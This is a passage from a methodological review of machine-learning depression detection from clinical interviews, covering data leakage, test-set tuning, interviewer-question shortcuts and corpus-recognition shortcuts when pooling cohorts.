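Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, assessed 66 studies that estimate severity from DAIC-WOZ. At least six leaked participants between sets, and another 16 described their data preparation too vaguely to check, so the share with leakage is between 9% and 33%. Sha and colleagues judged that 12 of a different group of 25 studies had leakage or were at high risk of it. Some of those judgments rest on weak evidence, such as suspiciously similar training and validation curves, so 12 is probably too high.

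Danylenko and Unold also created a leak on purpose. They set aside a fifth of the DAIC-WOZ participants as a final test set and ran cross-validation on the rest, using single utterances of 10 to 30 seconds. They kept each person's utterances in the same group in one version and distributed utterances at random in the other. They ran each version 25 times and reported R² and the average error. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average score, and negative for anything worse.

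| Audio model | Validation error | Validation R² | Final test error | Final test R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants kept apart | 4.98 points | −0.25 | 5.00 points | −0.06 |
| Participants mixed | 3.60 points | 0.26 | 5.37 points | −0.25 |

Judged only by its validation error of 3.60, the model outperformed the validation results of all five studies that Danylenko and Unold considered well documented. But on new people, its error was higher than the 5.15 points obtained by always predicting the training average.

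The leak also made the model worse. Training was set to stop when the validation error no longer fell. Because the validation set included voices from the training set, memorizing them kept lowering the error, so training ran longer and the model overfitted to those speakers. For a model that used only the words, the leak raised validation R² from −0.24 to −0.05 but made no difference on the final test. Transcripts apparently contain less information about who is speaking than audio does.

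Speech may still carry information about severity, even though the values without leakage were negative. Danylenko and Unold gave every utterance the severity score of the whole interview, but many utterances may contain no sign of depression. They suggest that rating whole interviews would work better.

### When the same person belongs in both sets

Whether speaker overlap between the training and test data counts as a leak depends on the claim being tested. A clinic that wants to monitor an existing patient can reasonably train a model on that patient's earlier recordings.

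In *Momentary Depression Severity Prediction in Patients With Acute Depression*, Hartnagel and colleagues (2024) studied 22 inpatients undergoing sleep deprivation therapy, which can lift depression within 36 hours. For up to 26 days, the patients rated their mood two or three times a day and recorded a short video about how they felt. The researchers then split the same 710 recordings in several ways.

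| Split | Test patients also in training? | R², random forest | R², XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients divided into five groups | No | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| First half of the study against second half | Only 3 patients | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| Alternate recordings | Yes | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Random recordings | Yes | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The models also failed when the researchers left one patient at a time out of the training data. Hartnagel and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn from the particular patient it will rate, which may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. Differences between patients made up 47% of the variation in mood scores. A model that only identified each patient and predicted that person's average score could therefore reach an R² of about 0.47, higher than any of these models did. The results do not show that the models could track changes in a patient's mood.

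Alternating the recordings between the training and test sets also lets a model use Tuesday and Thursday to predict Wednesday, when a clinic would not yet have Thursday's recording. The chronological split was meant to prevent this, but patients joined one after another over three years, so most patients in the second half had no recordings in the first. A fair test of a personal model would be to train it on each patient's first days and score it on their later ones.

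### Choosing settings on the test set

The second mistake can happen even when no one appears in both sets. If a developer tries many combinations of features, classifier type, settings and cut-off, and reports the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck.

Luck can raise the best score considerably when the test set is small. If 96 models each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best of them would be expected to score about 85% on a test set of 56 people. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it always biases the best score upward.

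Only 20 of the 66 studies reviewed by Danylenko and Unold reported results on a separate test set. The others reported results on the validation set, which developers commonly use to choose a model or decide when to stop training. A favorable random division of people can also inflate the result. When Sha and colleagues repeated their comparison of recordings 50 times, accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. Their classifier's training involves no randomness, so the variation came from which people were in each set. Of the 25 studies Sha and colleagues reviewed, only one averaged its results over several random starting points.

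Nested cross-validation prevents this by keeping every choice away from the people who supply the score:

1. Divide the participants into, say, five groups and set one aside.
2. Run a second cross-validation within the other four groups, compare all the candidate features, settings and cut-offs there, and keep the best.
3. Retrain the model with those choices on all four groups, then score the fifth group once.
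4. Repeat until each group has had its turn, and combine the results.

The rule covers every step that learns from the data, such as selecting acoustic measurements in the pregnancy study. Even rescaling the measurements to a common range can leak information about the test set, so Sha and colleagues used only the training set to calculate the averages for this step. The five rounds may produce different choices, so the final figure applies to the procedure for building models rather than to one finished model.

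A fixed division into training, development and test sets also keeps tuning separate from testing, with less computing. DAIC-WOZ comes with 107 people for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* used the development set to choose its cut-off and set the weights for sound, words and timing. The drawback is that the final score depends on only 47 people, and other teams have used the same test set.

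### What careful splitting gives on E-DAIC

When Ishikawa and Duke held out one E-DAIC participant at a time, they also tested a classifier trained on the transcripts alone. It did worse than the prompted language model and worse than a model that combined the two.

| Model | Macro-F1 | AUC | Cases caught (of 86) | False alarms (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on transcripts only | 0.621 | 0.647 | 43 | 48 |
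| Language model only | 0.686 | 0.825 | 58 | 51 |
| Combination | 0.723 | 0.768 | 54 | 34 |

For the language model, they chose the cut-off again in each of the 275 rounds, without using the participant left out of that round. The cut-off stayed between 0.13 and 0.17, so it hardly depended on any one participant.

The 0.723 is the highest macro-F1 Ishikawa and Duke know of under this procedure, though it is lower than many results reported on the official test set. Compared with the language model alone, the combination raised 17 fewer false alarms but missed four more cases, a net gain of 13 correct answers among 275 people, with no confidence interval for the difference. The classifier trained on the transcripts detected only half of the cases, so most of the performance seems to come from the language model, which was not trained on E-DAIC. Adding sound and video brought no consistent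 gain. Because Ishikawa and Duke made these comparisons on the same 275 people, even 0.723 may be slightly too high.

Most papers on E-DAIC instead report a score on the official test set of 56 people, and readers compare these scores to decide which method is best. To test whether such rankings are reliable, Ishikawa and Duke built 96 models from eight combinations of sound, video, text and language-model score, two ways of summarizing an interview, and six types of classifier. They ranked the models twice, first by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test set and then by performance on the test set.

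The models' rankings in cross-validation and on the official test were only moderately correlated (rank correlation 0.70). The winner in cross-validation came 20th on the official test, and the official winner had come 41st in cross-validation. No model was in the top three of both rankings. About a quarter of all pairs of models had opposite orders in the two rankings.

The disagreement has more than one cause, because all 56 test participants talked to the software-run interviewer, unlike most of the other 219. To measure the effect of chance alone, Ishikawa and Duke resampled the 56 test participants with replacement 4,000 times and ranked the models each time. The official winner came first in only 32.3% of the samples, and its rank varied from 1st to about 19th. A lead of a few points on this test set is therefore poor evidence that one method is better than another, even if the methods'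 developers made no mistakes.

### Training a model to ignore the speaker

Some researchers try to remove the voice from what the model learns. Ravi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Step Towards Preserving Speakers' Identity While Detecting Depression Via Speaker Disentanglement*, were early to apply this idea to depression. In speaker-adversarial training, two classifiers read the encoder's embeddings. One tries to detect depression and the other tries to name the speaker. The encoder learns to help the first and hinder the second, by making this quantity as small as possible:

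depression error − λ × speaker-naming error

The number λ sets how strongly the training punishes features that reveal the speaker.

*Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (Tabaraei, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2026) added this to a model that uses sound and words from 116 Italian interviews in ANDROIDS. It used the corpus's own five-group split, in which no participant appears in more than one group. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 93.2%, and F1 from 90.9% to 94.2%.

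The gain in accuracy amounts to about three more people classified correctly, and it was not statistically significant in Tabaraei and colleagues' own test. It also comes from a single run on one corpus. Before adding the speaker penalty, they had compared 36 combinations of audio features, text features and segment length, apparently on the same five groups used for the final score, so the overall accuracy of 93% may also be too high. They do not report whether the speaker became harder to recognize. Wang, Ravi and Alwan (2023) did check this in *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals*.

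Yeh and colleagues tried the method on six versions of their models. On new speakers, accuracy rose in three and fell in three. The retrained wav2vec model improved from 58.74% to 62.36%, but the best model dropped from 70.31% to 66.57%. The method also did not hide the speakers well. When the test speakers also appeared in the training set, 67% of them could still be identified from the retrained wav2vec model, down from 91%, and the model's accuracy on depression stayed at about 95%.

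Part of the difficulty may be that each person in the data has only one label. Any feature that separates cases from non-cases then also narrows down who is speaking, so training a model to detect cases conflicts with training it to ignore speaker identity. Recordings of the same people both when depressed and when well would ease this conflict. For now, speaker-adversarial training is worth trying, but it does not replace a participant-disjoint split, which is also the only way to find out whether the training has worked.

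### New people under the old protocol

Even a perfect split can only show how well a model works on new people under the same protocol. Recruitment, interviewer, questions, equipment and outcome instrument stay the same, so a model that relies on something peculiar to that protocol will do equally well on both sides of the split. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced two published models that scored about 0.95 on new participants from their own corpora but did far worse on most other corpora.

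## Checking whether the interviewer's questions give away the answer

The interviewer's questions are part of the protocol, and they can reveal who is depressed. A semi-structured interview has a set list of topics, but the interviewer chooses follow-up questions based on the answers. For example, the interviewer asks more about depression if a participant mentions a diagnosis, and otherwise moves on to the next topic. The questions therefore partly reflect the answers, and a model can use them to identify many of the depressed participants without using anything the participants said.

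DAIC-WOZ makes this easy because Ellie's operator chose from only 191 prompts, so a follow-up question has the same wording in every interview. One of them is "Do you still go to therapy now?", which makes sense only after a participant has mentioned treatment. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, give an example from interview 381, in which the participant reports being diagnosed with depression at about age ten. Ellie asks whether they still go to therapy. They say they have not gone since they were a teenager, and Ellie asks why they stopped. From these follow-ups alone, a model can infer that the participant once had treatment, but not how they felt in the past two weeks, which is what the PHQ-8 measures.

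Suppose 30 of 100 people are cases, and 20 of the cases and 10 of the 70 non-cases have had therapy and so get the therapy question. A program that flags everyone who gets the question catches 20 cases and raises 10 false alarms, for a macro-F1 of 0.76. In a psychiatric clinic where all 100 patients have had therapy and 30 are currently depressed, the same program flags everyone, and its macro-F1 falls to 0.23.

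### Models that read only the interviewer's words

Burdisso and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this shortcut on DAIC-WOZ. They trained two kinds of model on the transcripts of 107 interviews and tested them on 35 others, 12 of them with depressed participants. One was Longformer, a language model designed for long documents. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which links words to the interviews they occur in and gives each word and each interview a probability of depression. They trained one version of each model on the participants' words and another on Ellie's.

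| Model | Words it read | Macro-F1 | Correct, of 35 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | Participant's | 0.72 | 26 |
| Longformer | Ellie's | 0.84 | 30 |
| GCN | Participant's | 0.85 | 30 |
| GCN | Ellie's | 0.88 | 31 |
| Both GCNs, flagging only when they agree | Each side separately | 0.90 | 32 |

The last column follows from the F1 scores that Burdisso and colleagues give for each group. Some of the differences are small, with the two GCNs only one person apart. The researchers had no separate test set, because the official test labels were not public, and they tried 100 combinations of settings for each model, so all five scores are probably too high.

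Where the evidence appears in the interview is more convincing than the comparison of scores. Given only the first half of Ellie's prompts, the Longformer had a macro-F1 of 0.60. Given only the second half, where Ellie asks about past mental health problems, it had 0.84, the same as with the whole interview. The difference between halves was much smaller for the participants' words, 0.67 against 0.73.

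Burdisso and colleagues also mapped where in each interview the words that the GCN associated with depression occur. In Ellie's speech, they fall in a narrow band just after the middle of most depressed participants' interviews, while in the participants' speech they are scattered throughout. In interview 381, the network relied on four of Ellie's questions and ignored "Have you been diagnosed with depression?" If Ellie also asks that question of participants who answer no, its presence reveals little about the answer, whereas she asks the follow-ups only after a yes.

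These results cast doubt on models that take the interviewer's questions as an extra input. Several such models had reported higher scores on DAIC-WOZ than models limited to the participant's words, and their developers credited the added context. *HiQuE* (2024) also builds the relation between primary and follow-up questions into the model's design. It outperformed earlier models on DAIC-WOZ, but without an interviewer-only baseline, we cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the participants.

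### Three corpora and a held-out test

In March 2026, Watawana and colleagues, including Burdisso, repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and the Italian corpus ANDROIDS. This time they also scored the models on the official test sets of the two English corpora. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Corpus and data | Longformer, participant | Longformer, interviewer | GCN, participant | GCN, interviewer |
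|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS, five-fold cross-validation | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC-WOZ, development set | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| E-DAIC, development set | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| DAIC-WOZ, test set | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the effect reversed for the Longformer, which did much better with the participant's words. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that uses context may be less prone to the shortcut than one that relies on keywords. That is possible, but the Longformer's results are also unstable. On the same 35 development interviews, the interviewer-only version scored 0.84 in 2024 but only 0.73 in 2026.

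On the test set, the GCN still did slightly better with the interviewer's words, but both of its versions scored 26 points lower than on the development set. Watawana and colleagues had chosen the settings that did best on the development set, so the test results are more reliable. Those results suggest that the shortcut in DAIC-WOZ is real but weaker than the 2024 scores implied.

On the E-DAIC test set, the Longformer scored 0.56 with the interviewer's words and 0.40 with the participant's. A program that calls all 56 people healthy would score 0.41, so the participant-only model had learned nothing useful. The gap between the two models is therefore not strong evidence that the interviewer's questions give away the answer.

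For the two English corpora, the maps again show narrow bands in the interviewer's speech. The GCN concentrated on three prompts, which ask how the person copes, whether they still go to therapy and whether therapy is useful. The question about still going to therapy does not separate the groups by itself, because a non-depressed participant in one E-DAIC interview is also asked it and answers "no absolutely not". That conversation then differs from the depressed participants' interviews, where Ellie goes on to ask whether therapy helps, and the model can use this difference.

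The maps come only from the GCN, so they do not show what the Longformer used. A scattered pattern does not prove Watawana and colleagues' suggestion that the participant-only model has found real signs of depression, because a person's accent or occupation would also affect their words throughout an interview.

### The puzzle of ANDROIDS

An interviewer-only score of 0.98 on ANDROIDS means about two mistakes in 116 people, which follow-up questions can't easily explain. The interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The prompts that the GCN picked out are about the participant's family, work and past week, and none of them depends on the participant having already mentioned being ill.

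Zhang and Poellabauer (2025), in *Mitigating Interviewer Bias in Multimodal Depression Detection*, also used five-fold cross-validation but got a very different result when they tested the interviewer-only method of Burdisso and colleagues. It scored an F1 of 0.84 on DAIC-WOZ but only 0.59 on ANDROIDS and 0.55 on the Chinese corpus EATD. They attribute the drop to shorter interviews with more generic questions.

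The transcripts may account for part of the conflict. ANDROIDS comes without transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues treated the gaps between the participant's turns as the interviewer's speech and ran a speech recognizer on them. They prepared E-DAIC the same way, and the published excerpts contain obvious errors. In one, Ellie appears to tell a participant "Thanks for watching!", a kind of phrase that recognizers trained on online videos can produce from silence or noise. In another, "why did you stop" appears as the participant's words. If patients and controls differed in background noise or in how long they paused, such errors could reveal the label even if the interviewer said nothing informative.

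The interviewers may also have behaved differently with patients. The recordings were made in mental health centers, and psychiatrists supplied the diagnoses, so an interviewer could have known who was a patient. Distinguishing between these explanations would require transcribing the interviewers' speech by hand and repeating the test. Until then, the ANDROIDS result is a good reason to distrust models that read both speakers' words in that corpus, though it is weak evidence that follow-up questions explain the result.

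### When the interviewer's words are useful

Some answers are ambiguous without the question. "Yes, nearly every day" could refer to exercise or crying. Zhang and Poellabauer's model takes the interviewer's questions as input, along with the participant's words and voice. Without the questions, its F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.70 on DAIC-WOZ, from 0.73 to 0.65 on ANDROIDS and from 0.72 to 0.70 on EATD. The drop on DAIC-WOZ could come from losing context for the answers or from losing questions that give away the label.

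To limit the shortcut without discarding the questions, they had a language model sort the questions into seven types, such as open-ended, supportive and specific probing. They then used adversarial training to keep the depression model from relying on question type, as others have done with the speaker's identity. Without the adversarial training, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.89 on DAIC-WOZ but fell slightly on ANDROIDS, from 0.73 to 0.70, and on EATD, from 0.72 to 0.71. Question type apparently helps to predict depression under Ellie's protocol but not under the other two. The small drops may be chance, since these are averages over five folds without confidence intervals, but a seven-point gain on only one corpus is what we would expect from a protocol shortcut.

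In *SIGMA*, removing the interviewer's turns from E-DAIC transcripts made a text model more accurate, with the average error falling from 3.76 to 3.36 points. Removing a useful shortcut should have made the model less accurate, but this experiment does not test what a model could do with all of Ellie's questions. The transcripts supplied with E-DAIC are meant to contain only the participant's side, and the software removed a median of just 8% of turns. The result therefore seems to show that stray fragments of Ellie's speech make the model less accurate.

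### Is talk about symptoms a shortcut?

The interviewer's questions still influence the transcript after the interviewer's words are removed. A participant who says "I haven't gone to therapy since I was a teenager" reveals that the interviewer asked about therapy. The protocol also determines how much of the interview is about symptoms, and a text model may depend on that.

Ishikawa and Duke tested this by comparing different passages from the same E-DAIC interviews. A language model, gpt-oss-20b, rated each chunk of the participant's speech from 0 (no depression-related content) to 3 (strong and direct content). They used these ratings to assemble two samples of at least ten seconds of speech for each person, one symptom-dense and one symptom-light, and ran trained text and audio models on both. Because each person is compared with themselves, differences between people cannot explain the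 result.

On average, the text model's estimated probability of depression was 0.422 higher on the symptom-dense passages, while the audio model's was 0.004 lower. For the 132 people with suitable samples of both kinds, the difference between the two models' shifts averaged 0.409 and was positive in all five training runs, which used different random starting points.

The text model's scores rose for people without depression too, since the average rise over all 275 people would have been only 0.31 even if the scores of all 86 cases had gone from 0 to 1. Some of the people without depression may have had mild symptoms, so part of their rise could be justified. But a clinic that asked more about sleep and mood than Ellie does could expect higher scores from the same patients, and a cut-off chosen on E-DAIC would then flag too many of them.

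The audio model's insensitivity to the topic is useful only if the model can also separate cases from non-cases, because a program that gave everyone the same score would pass this test too. Audio has contributed very little on E-DAIC. *SIGMA*'s audio-only model had a concordance correlation of 0.002 with the PHQ-8 score, compared with 0.746 for its text-only model.

Ishikawa and Duke point out that what a person says about mood, sleep, appetite or suicidal thoughts is clinically meaningful, so a model that uses it is not necessarily taking a shortcut. Psychiatrists ask about these things because the answers are evidence, and a model that ignored them would be a poor clinical aid. A statement like "I can't get out of bed" describes a symptom whether or not anyone asked. The therapy question, however, reflects a person's treatment history and the interviewer's script.

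The objection therefore depends on what developers claim the model can do. A rating that needs symptom questions may be valid in interviews that include them, but a model that is supposed to work on any speech, such as a phone call about a delivery, has to work when nobody mentions symptoms.

Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, measured how much difference this makes. They recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each of them twice in one session. The first interview covered the person's life history, including education, relationships, health and plans. The second consisted of ten questions based on the formal criteria for a major depressive episode, and the number of symptoms present was the score to predict. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated that score from each transcript, without training on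 the interviews.

| Transcript the model read | Correlation with the diagnostic interview score | Correlation with PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic interview | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Life history interview | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The 0.90 is so high because the transcript contains the answers that produced the score. Li and colleagues call this criterion contamination and argue that such a test measures whether a model can act as a second rater of the same interview. The advantage disappeared against the PHQ-9, which each person filled in separately. The PHQ-9 had a correlation of only 0.58 with the diagnostic interview score, so the model predicted that score from the life history about as well as the questionnaire did.

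That is encouraging for ratings based on ordinary conversation, but the life history interview asked about sleep, eating and mental health, so it included some talk of symptoms. Leaving out the sleep item lowered the correlation by about 0.04, and leaving out appetite made almost no difference. The participants all came from one university. The model was also much worse at rating individual symptoms than the total. Of the symptoms it marked as present from the life histories, only 37% were present according to the diagnostic interview.

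DAIC-WOZ falls between these two cases. Its labels come from a separate questionnaire, the PHQ-8, but Ellie asks about some of the same symptoms. A developer who claims only to rate interviews like these should list the questions and ask them of everyone. The obvious alternative to such a system is the PHQ-8 itself, which gets the same information from eight direct questions. A developer who makes the broader claim should report accuracy on speech that barely mentions symptoms, as well as on whole interviews.

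### Does a model with no training on the corpus avoid the problem?

A prompted language model is not given the labels in DAIC-WOZ or E-DAIC, so it cannot learn that one of Ellie's prompts tends to go with a high PHQ-8 score. Ishikawa and Duke use this argument to defend their language-model rating, which had an AUC of 0.825 on E-DAIC. The model processed both sides of the conversation but passed only a single probability to the trained classifier, which therefore had no access to the wording, order or position of the questions.

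Without examples from the corpus, a language model can't learn which questions its interviewers tend to ask depressed participants. But its general training is enough for it to infer from "Do you still go to therapy now?" that the person has probably had treatment. Ishikawa and Duke do not report a version given only the participant's words, so their result does not show how much the follow-up questions contributed.

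In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) directly estimates how much the interviewer's questions give away. He applied 11 open models to the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews with various prompts and scoring methods, making 880 raters that read either the participant's words or the whole conversation. Their median AUC was 0.75. When the models read only the side of Ellie, the interviewer, the median was 0.59, which is above chance but slightly below the 0.60 he had predicted. An untrained model can therefore get some information from the questions, but most of its accuracy seems to come from what the participant says.

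A low interviewer-only score does not rule out an effect when a model reads both sides, because a follow-up question may change how the model interprets an ambiguous answer. Lin compared raters that read the whole conversation with otherwise identical raters that read only the participant's words. Each rater had to select the same number of people, so that a general tendency to give high scores would not affect the comparison. Adding Ellie's side changed the decision for 17% of participants, but reversing the order of the answer letters changed it for 21%. Language-model ratings are so sensitive to small changes in the input that the 17% cannot be attributed to the shortcut.

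Prompting a model without training it removes the corpus-specific part of the problem. A developer can measure the smaller part that remains by running the same prompt three times, on the participant's words, the interviewer's words and both. If the ratings based on both are better than those based on the participant's words alone, the developer still has to find out whether the gain comes from context or from questions that give away the answer, for example by testing on interviews in which everyone gets the same questions.

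### Baselines to run before trusting a score

An evaluator can check for protocol shortcuts with four simple models. Each must use the same participant-disjoint split as the main model and get as much tuning. The evaluator should report their results beside the score of a baseline that makes the same prediction for every participant.

| Baseline | What the model receives | Meaning of a good score | Meaning of a score near chance |
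|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer-only | The interviewer's words | The questions reveal the label, and any model that reads them may be using this | This type of model found no shortcut in the wording of the questions |
| Timing-only | The number and length of turns and pauses, without words or sound | Pauses, talkativeness or the length of the interview predict the label | Timing alone does not explain the main result |
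| Silence-only | Stretches in which nobody speaks | Cases and non-cases differ in room, microphone or processing | No sign of a shortcut in the background sound |
| Participant-only audio | The participant's turns, with the interviewer's voice removed | The voice or the recording carries information, and the silence-only score helps to tell which | The main model's accuracy probably comes from words, timing or the interviewer |

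If one model scores near chance when given only the interviewer's words, another type of model may still be able to predict the answer from them. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, a Longformer given only these words scored 0.53, and a GCN given the same words scored 0.62. At least one simple keyword model and one language model are therefore worth trying.

A good score from timing alone needs a closer look because slow speech and long pauses are recognized signs of depression. The evaluator should separate the participant's pauses from measures the interviewer controls, such as the number of questions and the total length. *SIGMA* includes such a test on E-DAIC, in which a linear model given only the number of participant utterances reached a concordance correlation of 0.141 on the test set. This is weak, but the audio-only models did little better when their input revealed the length of the interview.

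The models detected the interview's length because of an easy technical mistake. A neural network usually needs inputs of equal length, so developers pad shorter interviews with zeros. Unless they set the network to stop where the speech ends, it processes the zeros too, and their number reveals how long the interview was. In *SIGMA*, audio-only models reached about 0.2 when they could read this padding and 0.002 when they could not. Prompted language models may have a related weakness. Lin found that the more accurate raters tended to flag talkative participants more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict.

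Research on Alzheimer's disease offers a serious example of a model relying on differences between recordings instead of signs of illness. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, studied the Pitt corpus, in which patients and healthy people describe a picture. A speech model given only the silent stretches distinguished patients from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy. They also trained a model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, where it was 83.1% accurate. The interviewers' health did not differ between the two groups, so the model must have been using something else in the recordings. After the researchers removed background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on silence fell to 63.1%.

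The evidence for such a shortcut in DAIC is much weaker. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, trained classifiers on the 275 E-DAIC recordings with three sets of acoustic features. Weighted F1, which counts each group in proportion to its size, was 0.66 to 0.74 on silence and 0.66 to 0.75 on the full recordings. They take the similarity as a sign that the models may be using background sound. But by their count only 66 of the 275 people are depressed, so a program that labelled everyone not depressed would score about 0.66. The classifiers therefore learned little from either input, and their similar scores are not evidence of a shared shortcut.

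Tests that use only the silences or only the participant's speech depend on separating these cleanly from the rest of the audio. A "silent" stretch may contain breathing or the end of a word, and Ellie's voice can leak into the participant's microphone. Someone should listen to a sample of the clips before interpreting the scores.

If the interviewer-only baseline performs almost as well as the full model, the developer should retrain the model on the participant's side of the interview alone and report that as the main result. The developer should then remove the answers to revealing follow-up questions, such as those about therapy, and score the model again. A large drop would mean that the model still depends on treatment history. The best remedy is to collect new interviews in which the interviewer does not know who is a patient and asks everyone the same questions in the same order.

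## Pooling several cohorts without rewarding a model for recognising the cohort

Depression corpora are small, so researchers often merge several to train on more speech and more kinds of speakers. In *Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained one model on five corpora, including DAIC-WOZ, EATD and D-Vlog, a set of YouTube video diaries. Using text and sound on EATD, it reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for a model of the same design trained only on EATD.

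Merging also creates a new shortcut, because the share of cases differs between corpora. In EATD, 30 of 162 people are cases (19%), while in D-Vlog, 555 of 961 videos are labelled depressed (58%). A model that can tell the two corpora apart can guess the label better than chance without detecting any sign of depression. The difference mostly reflects how researchers recruited people, so the shortcut does not help in a clinic.

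Chen and colleagues balanced cases and non-cases in EATD's training data and scored each corpus separately, which limited how much a model could gain by recognising the corpus. A pooled evaluation instead treats people from all the corpora as one group. Splitting the data so that no participant is in both the training and test sets does not remove this shortcut, because both sets still contain people from every corpus.

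### How well the corpus alone ranks people

Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, calculate how much a model could gain from recognising the corpus. They imagine a program that knows only which corpus each person comes from and scores everyone by the proportion of depression cases in their corpus. The corpus-only AUC is that program's AUC on the pooled data.

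Suppose corpus A has 50 cases among 100 people and corpus B has 10 among 100. Everyone in A scores 0.50 and everyone in B scores 0.10. The 60 cases and 140 non-cases make 8,400 pairs:

- In 4,500 pairs, the case is from A and the non-case from B, so the program ranks them correctly.
- In 500 pairs, the case is from B and the non-case from A, so the program ranks them wrongly.
- In 3,400 pairs, both people are from the same corpus and tie, which counts as half a correct answer.

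The corpus-only AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) ÷ 8,400, or 0.738, although the program cannot distinguish any two people within a corpus. For any number of corpora, the formula is:

corpus-only AUC = (W + T ÷ 2) ÷ (all cases × all non-cases)

W is the number of pairs in which the case's corpus has a higher share of cases than the non-case's corpus. T is the number of pairs in which the two shares are equal, including every pair from the same corpus.

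Polak and colleagues merged five corpora with 590 people in total. They used 141 people from DAIC-WOZ, the reading task from ANDROIDS, and two Mandarin cohorts, MPDD-Elderly and MPDD-Young.

| Corpus | Cases | Non-cases | Share of cases | Non-cases in corpora with a lower share | Pairs ranked correctly | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | 58 | 54 | 52% | 386 | 22,388 | 3,132 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 41 | 100 | 29% | 286 | 11,726 | 4,100 |
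| EATD | 30 | 132 | 19% | 154 | 4,620 | 3,960 |
| MPDD-Elderly | 11 | 76 | 13% | 78 | 858 | 836 |
| MPDD-Young | 10 | 78 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 780 |
| Total | 150 | 440 | 25% | | 39,592 | 12,808 |

There are 150 × 440 = 66,000 pairs, so the corpus-only AUC is (39,592 + 6,404) ÷ 66,000, or 0.697. Only 19% of the pairs in the pooled AUC compare two people from the same corpus; the other 81% compare people recorded under different protocols.

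### Whether models can use the shortcut

A model can use the shortcut only if it can recognize the corpus from the speech. Polak and colleagues represented each person's speech either as the 88 eGeMAPS measures or as embeddings from one of five pretrained encoders. From these representations, a simple classifier identified the right corpus for 97.5% to 99.8% of people, compared with 27.5% for always choosing the largest corpus. The researchers had already set every recording to the same loudness and sampling rate. Language cannot fully explain this accuracy, because three of the corpora are in Mandarin and a classifier using only the language would be right about 70% of the time. Wiley and colleagues likewise found that a recording's source is easier to detect than depression.

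The researchers then trained logistic regressions to detect depression. They tested them with ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the merged group and with leave-one-corpus-out testing, which tests a model on each of the five corpora in turn after training it on the other four.

| Representation | AUC, pooled | AUC, corpus held out |
|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS | 0.629 | 0.475 |
| WavLM-Base | 0.675 | 0.467 |
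| WavLM-Base+ | 0.680 | 0.472 |
| HuBERT | 0.665 | 0.456 |
| XLS-R | 0.725 | 0.434 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 0.681 | 0.461 |

The pooled results suggest modest accuracy, but the held-out results show none. A developer who chose a representation by its pooled score would pick XLS-R, which did worst on held-out corpora.

All six held-out AUCs are below chance, which is odd. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, describe one way this can happen. Holding out cases lowers the share of cases in the training data, so a model that mostly predicts the training average gives the held-out cases low scores. On random data, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23 when they left out one person at a time.

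This is probably not the main cause here. Polak and colleagues gave cases and non-cases equal total weight within each training corpus, which keeps the weighted average the same whichever corpus is left out. The effect also requires combining scores from different rounds before calculating the AUC, and they do not say whether they did this.

Another possibility is that the same speech measures rise with depression in some corpora and fall with it in others. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for cognitive decline. Of 70 speech and language measures, 59 were higher in patients in at least one of four corpora and lower in at least one other. But about 61 would do this if each direction were random. Most of the measures may therefore have no consistent relation to the illness, which would explain an AUC near 0.5 better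 than one clearly below it.

### Is the gap due to the shortcut?

A model might do worse on a held-out corpus simply because the language and task are new. Polak and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether differences in the share of cases also contribute to the gap between pooled and held-out AUCs.

In the first, they shuffled the depression labels among people in the same corpus. This broke any real link between a person's voice and label but left the number of cases in each corpus unchanged. The pooled AUC was still 0.060 higher than the held-out AUC, averaged over four encoders, and real signs of depression can't explain that difference. The gap was smaller for merged groups in which the shortcut was worth less:

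| Merged corpora | People | Corpus-only AUC | Gap with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mandarin corpora | 337 | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| The same, plus DAIC-WOZ | 478 | 0.621 | 0.023 |
| The same, plus ANDROIDS | 590 | 0.697 | 0.060 |

The shortcut would produce this order, but three numbers would fall in that order by chance one time in six. Each step also added more people and another language.

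The second experiment kept the true labels but removed people until about 19% of each corpus were cases. The corpus-only AUC fell to 0.501, so recognizing the corpus no longer helped rank people. The gap nearly disappeared for WavLM-Base and became slightly negative for eGeMAPS, whereas it should have remained if unfamiliar languages and equipment fully explained it.

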